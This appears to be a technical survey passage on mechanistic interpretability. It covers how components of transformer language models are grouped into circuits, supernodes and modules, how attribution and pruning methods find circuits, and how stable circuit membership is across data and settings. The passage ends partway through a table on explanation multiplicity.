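# Grouping neural network components into circuits and modules: methods, overlap and membership

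## What is grouped, and what circuits, supernodes and modules are

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Most of its findings concern a single part. For example, a researcher shows that a certain attention head matters when a model completes a certain kind of sentence, or that a certain direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) becomes active on mentions of basketball. One part rarely accounts for a whole behaviour, so researchers collect parts into groups. A *component* is any part of a network that a researcher treats as one unit. A *circuit* is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour. A *supernode* is a set of components inside a circuit that play the same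 role there and that the researcher merges into one. A *module* is a group of components made by dividing up the whole network without first choosing a behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the *residual stream*, a running sum that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer contains an attention block and a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and each block adds its output to the sum:

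r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) the attention output and m(i) the MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

An attention block consists of several *attention heads*. Each head moves information between token positions, and its attention pattern sets how much it takes from each earlier position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands that position's vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. The entries of the longer list are the *neurons*. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

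Neurons are awkward units because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this. It rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of learned directions plus an error:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

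The directions v are the *features*, b is a constant vector, and the weights f are nearly all zero on any given input. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) puts the error at 1 to 15% of the variance in x for its autoencoders. A *transcoder* also learns sparse features, but researchers train it to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, used a version whose features read at one layer and write to all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with these features left the top predicted token unchanged on about half of the test prompts.

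A network's architecture determines its neurons, but the interpreter learns the features through training, and a different training procedure gives different features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore treats a graph of features as a hypothesis about the computation.

Researchers disagree about whether features are worth that dependence. Marks and colleagues compared features with neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model, on subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents"). Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reran the benchmark on the larger Llama 3.1 8B and found that much of the gap came from how earlier work had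 defined a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP output, after the projection back down. Using the entries before that projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and with a better scoring method some 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results. This removes much of the argument that features give sparser circuits. The argument that features are easier to interpret is harder to settle, because Marks's crowdworkers rated features as clearly more interpretable than neurons but did not rate the kind of neuron Arora and Wu used.

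### The computational graph and a first circuit

To look for a circuit, researchers draw the network as a *computational graph*, of which the circuit is a small subgraph. Components are the nodes, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first can reach the input of the second. Every output stays in the residual stream, so each node has edges to all downstream nodes, not only those in the next layer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks.

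*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small for *indirect object identification* (IOI), the example that most later work returns to. The task is to finish a sentence that names two people and then has one of them give something to the other. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, occurs twice. The researchers measured success by the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

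To find the responsible heads, they used *ablation*, which means overwriting a component's activation and seeing how the output changes. The simplest way is to set the activation to zero, but later components may depend on its usual average value, and zeroing gave noisy results. They instead replaced it with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. A head that normally passes on "Mary" then passes on something like an average name, so later components still receive the information that a name is present, but not which name it is.

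A related intervention, *activation patching*, overwrites the activation with its value on one specific other input. Wang and colleagues refined this into path patching, which changes only what a head sends along chosen paths. They started at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) directly raised the score of the right name. Four earlier heads mattered because they influenced where those three attended, and a further set supplied the four with their information. At each step, the researchers looked at attention patterns and ran tests designed for the suspected function. For example, they tested whether the three heads nearest the output copy whatever name they attend to. These heads did so in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

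The result was 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
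| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over copying if the Name Movers are ablated |

The researchers sorted the heads into classes partly by their position in the trace and partly by judging their attention patterns. Of the four heads that most affected what the S-Inhibition heads pass on, two attended to the first "John" and two to the token after it, so the researchers split them into Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Three others had less distinct patterns and were added to those classes as "fuzzy" members. The researchers left the MLP blocks intact throughout. Ablating all of them after the first layer destroys the behaviour, so the 26 heads account for how names move through the network but not for the whole behaviour.

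### Scoring everything at once

Patching needs a separate run of the model for each component or edge, which gets expensive as models grow. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects together from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes per small change in an activation, so multiplying it by the actual change gives an estimate of the whole effect. For an edge from node u to node v,

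score ≈ (z′ − z) · g

where z is the output of u on the original sentence, z′ its output on a corrupted one, and g the gradient of the loss (the success measure with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of v. Hanna and colleagues corrupted IOI sentences by changing the second "John" to a third name, which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. Two forward passes and one backward pass are then enough to score every edge in the graph.

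The estimate assumes that the slope at the original sentence holds all the way to the corrupted one, and it can fail badly. Suppose the loss has levelled off at z. The gradient is then close to zero and so is the score, even if moving the whole distance to z′ would change the loss a great deal. Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG (the letters stand for integrated gradients), takes the gradient at several points on the straight line between the two inputs and averages:

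score ≈ (z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Five points were enough in their tests, and the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain EAP. Most later methods start by ranking components or edges by an *attribution score* of this kind, then keep the top of the list.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, point out that the choice of corrupted input largely defines the task. If the corruption swaps a name for a random one, the scores show which components favour the right name over a random name, which is a narrower task than producing the right name at all.

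### Faithfulness and overlap

Hanna's comparison needs a measure of how good a circuit is. *Faithfulness* is how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The usual formula, which Mueller and colleagues took over from Marks, is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the measure of success, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.9 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.8.

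A faithfulness score of 0.8 can mean different things in different papers. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit reaches 87% of GPT-2 small's performance, but they divided by the full model's score without subtracting a baseline. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that scores can also exceed 1, because a circuit can outperform the model it comes from. The IOI circuit does so without its two Negative Name Mover heads, with a logit difference of 4.07 against the model's 3.56. This is a success if the aim is to find what helps with the task, but an error if the aim is to describe what the model does, so Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two separate scores.

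To compare two groups with each other, researchers mostly use the *Jaccard index*, the number of members the groups share divided by the number of members in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 0 for groups with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. Wang and colleagues also tested a reduced IOI circuit of 13 heads, without the Negative, Backup and fuzzy members. All 13 belong to the full circuit of 26, so the index is 13 / 26, or 0.5. Yet the smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, at least as close as the full circuit did. Hanna and colleagues found circuits that overlapped heavily with a reference but still differed in faithfulness, so overlap and faithfulness have to be measured separately.

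### Which question each group answers

A circuit is the set of parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. Its members may change if we use different prompts, a different measure of success or a different ablation method.

A supernode is a group of parts that do the same job within a circuit. The term comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different letter cases and contexts. For this prompt only the word's first letter, D, mattered, and all three features fed the same later ones, so the researchers merged them. They grouped features by hand, using whichever similarity was relevant to the claim they were making. On a prompt where capital letters made a difference, the same three features might well belong in separate supernodes.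 The seven classes in the IOI circuit were already groups by role, but their members were attention heads rather than features.

Modules divide up the whole network, regardless of what it is doing at the moment. Finding them requires a relation between components that holds across inputs. The weights that connect components are the obvious candidate, but they are of limited use on their own. Ameisen and colleagues computed such weights between transcoder features and found interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so even features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. Many of the strongest connections made little sense until the researchers added data on which features are active at the same time.

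All three kinds of group present the same two difficulties. First, groups share members. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks have most of their components in common across six tasks, whether or not the tasks are related. Simple statistics that treat groups as independent give wrong results when the same component counts several times. Second, there is no independent list of members to check against. Geneticists can consult curated gene sets, but for a circuit that a model learned in ordinary training, researchers have only the method that found it and the cut-off that someone chose. Wang and colleagues, for example, included eight backup heads using a 2% threshold that they called arbitrary.

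## Combining scores from many prompts into one circuit

An attribution score applies to one component on one prompt, but a circuit should account for a behaviour across many prompts. Researchers therefore choose a unit, score every unit on every prompt, combine the scores, apply a cutoff, and check that the remaining graph still connects the input to the output. In the usual workflow, as Rai and colleagues describe it, researchers average each edge's scores over the dataset. The circuit is then the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on held-out prompts.

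*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the circuit as a statistical estimate. The dataset is a sample of the prompts that could bring out the behaviour, and the average score estimates a component's expected effect over all of them. The circuit therefore depends on the model, the sample, and the rules for combining scores and cutting components.

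### Choosing the unit

Units can be nodes (heads, MLP blocks, neurons or features) or the edges between them. Edges allow finer choices, because keeping a node means keeping everything it sends to later nodes, including what is irrelevant to the task. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges when they measure circuit size, and they think this is why node-level circuits did poorly.

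The unit being scored also has to mean the same thing on every prompt. A head in layer 9 does, but a head in layer 9 at the fifth token does only if all prompts follow a template that puts the same kind of word in the same place. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) used such templates in *RelP* so that they could average feature scores position by position. Without templates, researchers have to sum scores over positions before combining them across prompts.

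### Combining the scores

Suppose there are four prompts and three components, and a positive score means that the component helps with the task.

| Component | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Signed mean | Median | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Z | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

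The signed mean ranks X first because of a single prompt. It gives Z a score of zero, although Z has a larger effect than Y on every prompt. The median, which Méloux and colleagues tried as an alternative, keeps only Y.

Averaging the absolute values ranks Z first. Taking the absolute value after averaging still leaves Z at zero, and only adds components that consistently hurt the task, like the Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit. But when absolute values are averaged, noise no longer cancels. A component whose score fluctuates around zero only because of noise gets a positive average, and more data does not bring it down.

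An edge's score can change sign depending on which prompts are used to compute it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the training data. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. They suspected noise and filtered out such edges by bootstrapping (recomputing the scores on resampled data). But the model may instead handle some prompts differently from others, in which case the filter removes edges that have real effects.

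A *consensus* rule works differently. It makes a separate circuit for each prompt and keeps the components that recur. Li and Subramani define it as

S_P = { c : (number of prompts i with c ∈ Cᵢ) / n ≥ P }

where Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, n the number of prompts, and P the share of prompts required. They took each Cᵢ to be the top K% of components on that prompt, with K between 1 and 30, and varied P from 50% to 100%.

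Suppose each Cᵢ in the example contains the two components with the largest absolute scores, which are X and Z on the first prompt and Y and Z on the other three. X is then in 25% of the circuits, Y in 75% and Z in all of them, so P = 50% keeps Y and Z and drops X, which had the highest mean. But if each Cᵢ contains only the component with the highest signed score, the four circuits are X, Z, Y and Y, and the same P keeps only Y. The result can therefore depend as much on the cut-off used to form each Cᵢ as on P.

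The two settings also limit the circuit's size. Every member of a consensus circuit at P = 50% appears in at least half of the per-prompt lists, so if each list holds 10% of the components, the consensus can hold at most 20%. It holds fewer components when the lists disagree. In Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, the lists disagreed so much that for most pairs of model and task, no consensus at P above 50% covered a measurable part of the individual lists.

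The better rule depends on the question. The mean estimates how much a component matters on average, and prompts with large effects dominate it. The consensus rule counts every prompt equally and ignores how far a component's score was above the cutoff. If 30% of the prompts are in the passive voice and need a set of heads that the other prompts don't use, the mean may well keep those heads, but a 50% consensus rule will drop them. Both rules return a single circuit, so neither can show that the model uses two mechanisms across the dataset.

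### Cutting the list

Keeping the top K% of components fixes the circuit's size in advance, which makes circuits easy to compare but assumes that every behaviour uses about the same share of the network. When few components matter, the rest of the quota is still filled, if necessary with components that score zero. The same percentage can also give very different numbers of components, depending on the unit. In the models that Li and Subramani studied, the top 10% is 23 to 119 heads and MLP blocks, but at least 22,900 neurons.

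With a fixed threshold, the circuit contains everything that scores above a set value, so a more complicated behaviour can have a larger circuit. This assumes that a given score means the same thing across tasks and models, which is doubtful when success is measured by a logit difference on one task and a probability difference on another, or when one model produces larger logits than another. In practice, researchers tune the threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, uses a separately chosen threshold for each model.

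Choosing the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness seems the most principled of these options, because it bases the cutoff on what the circuit does. But "smallest" here only means the shortest stretch from the top of the ranked list that reaches the target, and a smaller set that skips some highly ranked edges might also reach it. The rule also works best if faithfulness rises steadily towards 1 as the circuit grows, and it often doesn't. When Mueller and colleagues ranked edges by signed EAP-IG scores for IOI in Gemma-2 2B, faithfulness averaged about 3 over all circuit sizes. The helpful edges were added first and the harmful ones were missing, so the circuit favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model did. Such a circuit can pass 80% faithfulness while still small, without containing anything like the Negative Name Movers.

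Ranking by absolute value includes the harmful edges, but Nikankin and colleagues found that it can select too many of them and make the circuit less faithful. To fix this, they reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value. The best share differed between models and tasks, so it is another setting to tune.

### Checking that the graph is connected

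The highest-scoring edges don't necessarily form a path. A high-scoring edge deep in the network carries only corrupted values if the circuit lacks the edges that would bring it information about the prompt. Such an edge is useless but still counts towards the circuit's size.

One solution is to build the circuit backwards. The researcher starts with the logits as the only node, then repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, along with the node at the edge's other end. This connects every edge to the output, and a final clean-up removes nodes with no incoming edges. However, each step considers only edges that lead directly into the current circuit, so a very important edge can't be added until the edge connecting it to the circuit has scored high enough to be added first.

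Nikankin and colleagues therefore posed the selection as an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Each edge e gets a variable x(e) that is 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 otherwise, and a solver finds the choice that maximises

Σ a(e) · x(e), subject to Σ x(e) ≤ k

where a(e) is the edge's score and k the largest number of edges allowed. Further constraints require every node in use, apart from the input and the output, to have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge in the circuit. Since edges only run forwards, anyone who follows them back from a node must eventually arrive at the input, so the constraints guarantee a complete path. The programme found edge sets with much higher total scores than the backward search, yet faithfulness hardly improved. The researchers concluded that the scores themselves are probably the bottleneck. The solver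 is also too slow for larger models.

### Searching by removing edges

The methods differ most in how they judge an edge. Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automated the kind of patching that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. It decides on each edge by experiment, so scoring and cutting happen together:

1. Start with the full graph and go through the nodes from the output back towards the input.
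2. For each edge into the current node, replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and run the model.
3. Compare the output with the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

In symbols, an edge e leaves the current circuit C if

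D(M ‖ C without e) − D(M ‖ C) < τ

where M is the full model and D the divergence, averaged over prompts. A higher τ gives a smaller and less faithful circuit. Because D compares whole distributions, it needs no right answer. It also grows whichever way the output shifts, so a component like Z would usually survive, at least while the circuit is still close to the full model.

On IOI, ACDC could recover a set of heads that all belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues had found. Its main drawback is that it needs a separate run for every edge. The result can also depend on the order in which edges are tested. If two edges do the same job, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes necessary.

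EAP and EAP-IG avoid these separate runs. The number of passes EAP-IG needs depends on where it averages the gradients. One variant moves the input embeddings step by step from the corrupted to the original prompt, and the network computes everything else from them. Five steps take five passes. The other variant moves the activations of each layer separately, so five steps take five passes per layer, or 60 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small.

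All of these estimates score each edge as if it alone changed, but isolating a circuit means ablating thousands of edges at once. Components that matter only when others are ablated, such as the Backup Name Movers, will therefore rank too low.

### Relevance patching

*Relevance patching* (RelP) keeps the formula of attribution patching but swaps the gradient g for another coefficient ρ:

score ≈ (z′ − z) · ρ

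The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining predictions. It starts with a number at the output, such as the logit difference, and distributes it backwards through the layers in proportion to what each component contributed, ideally keeping the total the same. For a transformer, this mostly means treating three quantities as constants during the backward pass: the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the factor by which an MLP's nonlinear function scales its input. The network then behaves like a linear one, without the local bends that make gradients misleading. The method takes the same amount of compute as plain attribution patching.

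Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with actual activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. The largest gap was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. This may be partly because RelP freezes attention weights, which hides any effect that works by changing where a later head attends, as the S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit do. For feature circuits in Pythia-70M, RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP also requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture, whereas a gradient is available for any network.

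### Learning which edges to keep

Instead of scoring edges one by one, researchers can train a mask over all of them together. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), the model's weights stay fixed and every edge gets a trainable number z between 0 and 1. The edge then carries

z · (clean activation) + (1 − z) · (corrupted activation)

Gradient descent adjusts all the z values to keep the output close to the full model's while making the circuit sparse. During training, each z is sampled from a distribution that favours exact zeros and ones, and a final threshold, such as 0.5, turns any remaining in-between values into zeros or ones. Because many edges are partly ablated at once, training can detect backups and other interactions that scoring one edge at a time misses.

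A mask still needs a cut-off, and the edges it keeps may not form a connected circuit. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes searching for the cut-off that removes about 98% of edges, and notes that the procedure doesn't ensure a path from start to end.

The clearest evidence for learned masks comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), where masks over nodes gave much smaller circuits than attribution scores at every level of task performance. But those models had been trained to have few nonzero weights, so the advantage may not carry over to ordinary models. The masks were also trained to minimise error on the task rather than distance from the full model's output, which favours components that help with the task. They were heavily tuned, with 32 rounds of eight parallel pruning jobs for each combination of model and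 task.

Attribution can reduce the compute needed to train masks. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) proposes discarding low-scoring edges with EAP, then training masks only on the rest. The initial pruning must be lenient, because heads that matter only in combination with others, such as the S-Inhibition heads, can have low scores and be lost before training.

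### How the methods compare

MIB avoids picking one cut-off by testing circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the full model. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, its two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do well on the task. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size match the full model. Both give little weight to small circuits, because those with up to 1% of the edges cover a hundredth of the range of sizes. A method could fail completely on circuits small enough to study by hand and still have a CMD of about 0.01.

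The table gives results for IOI on MIB's private test set, whose names and objects do not appear in the public data. The last three methods are later submissions.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.01 | 0.48 | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.26 | 0.27 |
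| EAP-IG, input steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| EAP-IG, activation steps | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| Learned masks | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with input steps did best on average across all tasks and models. Learned masks scored nearly as well on CMD but ran out of memory on the larger models. The masks' CPR was near 1, as expected of a method that imitates the full model.

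Actually patching every edge did surprisingly badly on Qwen, even though the other scores only approximate it. It also did badly on a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. They measured how often a true circuit edge ranks above a false one, where guessing scores about 0.5. Actual patching scored 0.28, while EAP-IG with activation steps scored 0.81. They ran patching, which is slow, on fewer examples, and this may explain part of the gap. But even exact effects of single edges don't predict what happens when many edges are removed together.

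*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises the competition that produced the later submissions. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG, and edge masks whose training starts from EAP-IG scores. Path scoring ablates whole routes from input to output, and the improved selection is Nikankin's.

Arad and colleagues report notable gains but no clear winner. Some of the gains look doubtful because the baselines they print next to the submissions match Mueller's results on the public test set. The improved selection has no advantage in CPR over the private-set baselines in the table, but the ensemble still leads on both models.

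The original MIB benchmark predates RelP, but Arora and colleagues substituted RelP for the gradient in MIB's best attribution methods and found that it works well for edges between heads and MLP blocks too. These comparisons leave out ACDC, and a more recent result suggests that the omission matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that in models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2 to 15%. This is compatible with MIB's results if EAP-IG does well overall across the range of circuit sizes but poorly on small circuits, which MIB barely tests. Accuracy is also a stricter measure than logit difference, since a slightly weaker preference for the right answer can make the model choose a wrong one. ACDC may still be the better choice for finding a small circuit in a model where running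 it is computationally feasible.

Two methods can both score well but disagree on a circuit's members. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and RelP on the same prompts and built consensus circuits with the same settings. For a given task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.23 share about 37% of their members.

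## Testing whether membership survives new data and other settings

EAP-IG and RelP find different circuits for the same task. Even a single method can find a circuit with some different members when researchers rerun it on new prompts or change one setting.

### A circuit as an estimate

When Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, the quantity to be estimated is each edge's average effect:

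μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)]

Here S is the effect of edge e on one prompt x with corrupted version x′, and E is the average over all pairs that could bring out the behaviour. A sample of pairs gives an estimate, m(e), and a selection rule A turns the estimates into a circuit:

C = A(m, Λ)

where Λ stands for the settings, such as the cut-off.

This gives four reasons why two circuits for one task might differ:

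- **The sampled prompts.** A different sample gives a different m(e). Adding prompts shrinks this error.
- **The corrupted inputs.** Changing x′ changes μ(e) itself, so two circuits can both be right but answer different questions.
- **The method.** EAP and its relatives only approximate S, and more data doesn't remove a systematic error in the approximation.
- **The settings.** The same scores give different circuits under different selection rules.

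Results may be unstable because the sample is too small, so instability doesn't prove that the behaviour has several equally good explanations. Having several such explanations would be a problem even with unlimited data.

### New prompts

For each prompt, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's approximate scores, it often exceeded the mean.

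A circuit's membership depends on each edge's average score, which varies less than its scores on individual prompts. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean (1/√1000). But if 50 edges have average scores within 3% of the cut-off, a new sample will change which of them are included, even though no average has moved much.

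To measure the effect on membership, the researchers ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset. A bootstrap resample has as many prompts as the original, drawn from it with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Besides IOI and subject-verb agreement, they used Greater-Than, where the model completes a sentence about a war and has to choose an end year later than the given start year. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

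| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
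| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The overall averages are 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should count as stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only GPT-2 small on the agreement task meets this criterion.

Oddly, the circuits varied much more across bootstrap resamples than across new datasets. The researchers take this to mean that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but new datasets contain sampling noise too. The bootstrap is designed to imitate drawing new samples, so averages from two resamples should differ about as much as averages from two new samples of the same size. The circuits also differed in quality. On IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits gave a different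 output from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but on only 15% with new datasets. The experiments probably differed in something besides the resampling, perhaps the number of prompts, so the bootstrap figures may overstate the instability.

### CEAP, a less noisy score

Part of the variation comes from the scoring formula, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a replacement. EAP-IG gives the gradients at all its steps the same weight, although the activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, *conductance-based EAP* (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change that took place in its own step:

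score ≈ (z₁ − z₀) · g₀ + (z₂ − z₁) · g₁ + … + (zₙ − zₙ₋₁) · gₙ₋₁

where z₀ is the activation on the original sentence, zₙ its value on the corrupted one, and gₖ the gradient at point k. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and to 1 in the second, with gradients of 2 and 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1, while CEAP gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. If the gradients hold throughout their steps, 1.8 is the actual change in the output.

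Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches by how much patching each one would change the total, and that the EAP-IG score can rank them incorrectly. The theorem covers only sums, but branches in a transformer also feed into one another, so the result is a reason to prefer CEAP but doesn't ensure a correct ranking.

The experiment used four subsamples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 per task. Each method found a circuit for every subsample, which gives six pairs to compare at each circuit size. The comparison covered two GPT-2 and two Pythia models on the same three tasks, with prompts from different templates kept apart. CEAP's average index was on par with or higher than EAP-IG's, with comparable faithfulness. This is encouraging, but six indices from four circuits are a small basis for judging spread. Both methods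 also used 200 steps, far more than the five that Hanna and colleagues found sufficient for faithfulness, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with the usual number of steps.

Wu and colleagues also found that faithfulness can vary greatly on single prompts. On one agreement prompt, the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit differed from the ideal value of 1 by 0.267, and adding more edges raised the error to about 80. The formula divides by the size of the model's own response to the corruption, so a small absolute error becomes very large when that response is close to zero. Large errors on a few such prompts are therefore weak evidence that a circuit has failed.

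### Other corruptions, methods and settings

In a separate test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings, and varied the noise strength from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the noise strength, and their overlap was most erratic around 0.2. A circuit found at one noise strength may therefore not hold at another.

They also ran seven combinations of method and settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each result with the most typical of the seven circuits. The lowest index on IOI was 0.071, but these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and circuits of nine and six edges with one edge in common would have that index. All seven also gave a different output from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour.

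The Greater-Than result is more troubling because two circuits that each matched the model on about 80% of prompts shared three of their 35 combined edges, an index of 0.086. One circuit came from taking the median over prompts and patching in corrupted values, and the other came from summing over prompts and patching in averages.

Even so, only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges appeared in any of 330 Greater-Than circuits made with many different settings. Of those 464 edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only a few in over 80%. The index counts every edge equally, so it can be low even when the circuits share the few edges that matter most.

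### Seven choices at once

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks how such differences affect the conclusion someone would draw from a circuit. The paper considers the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale argues that a circuit is poor evidence for this purpose if a second competent analyst, using other defensible settings, would have filed an incompatible explanation.

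The study uses IOI in GPT-2 small and crosses seven choices, with every option taken from published implementations:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 |
| Kind of ablation | 7 |
| Corrupted inputs, for the kinds of ablation that use them | 4 |
| Measure of success | 4 |
| Threshold | 3 |
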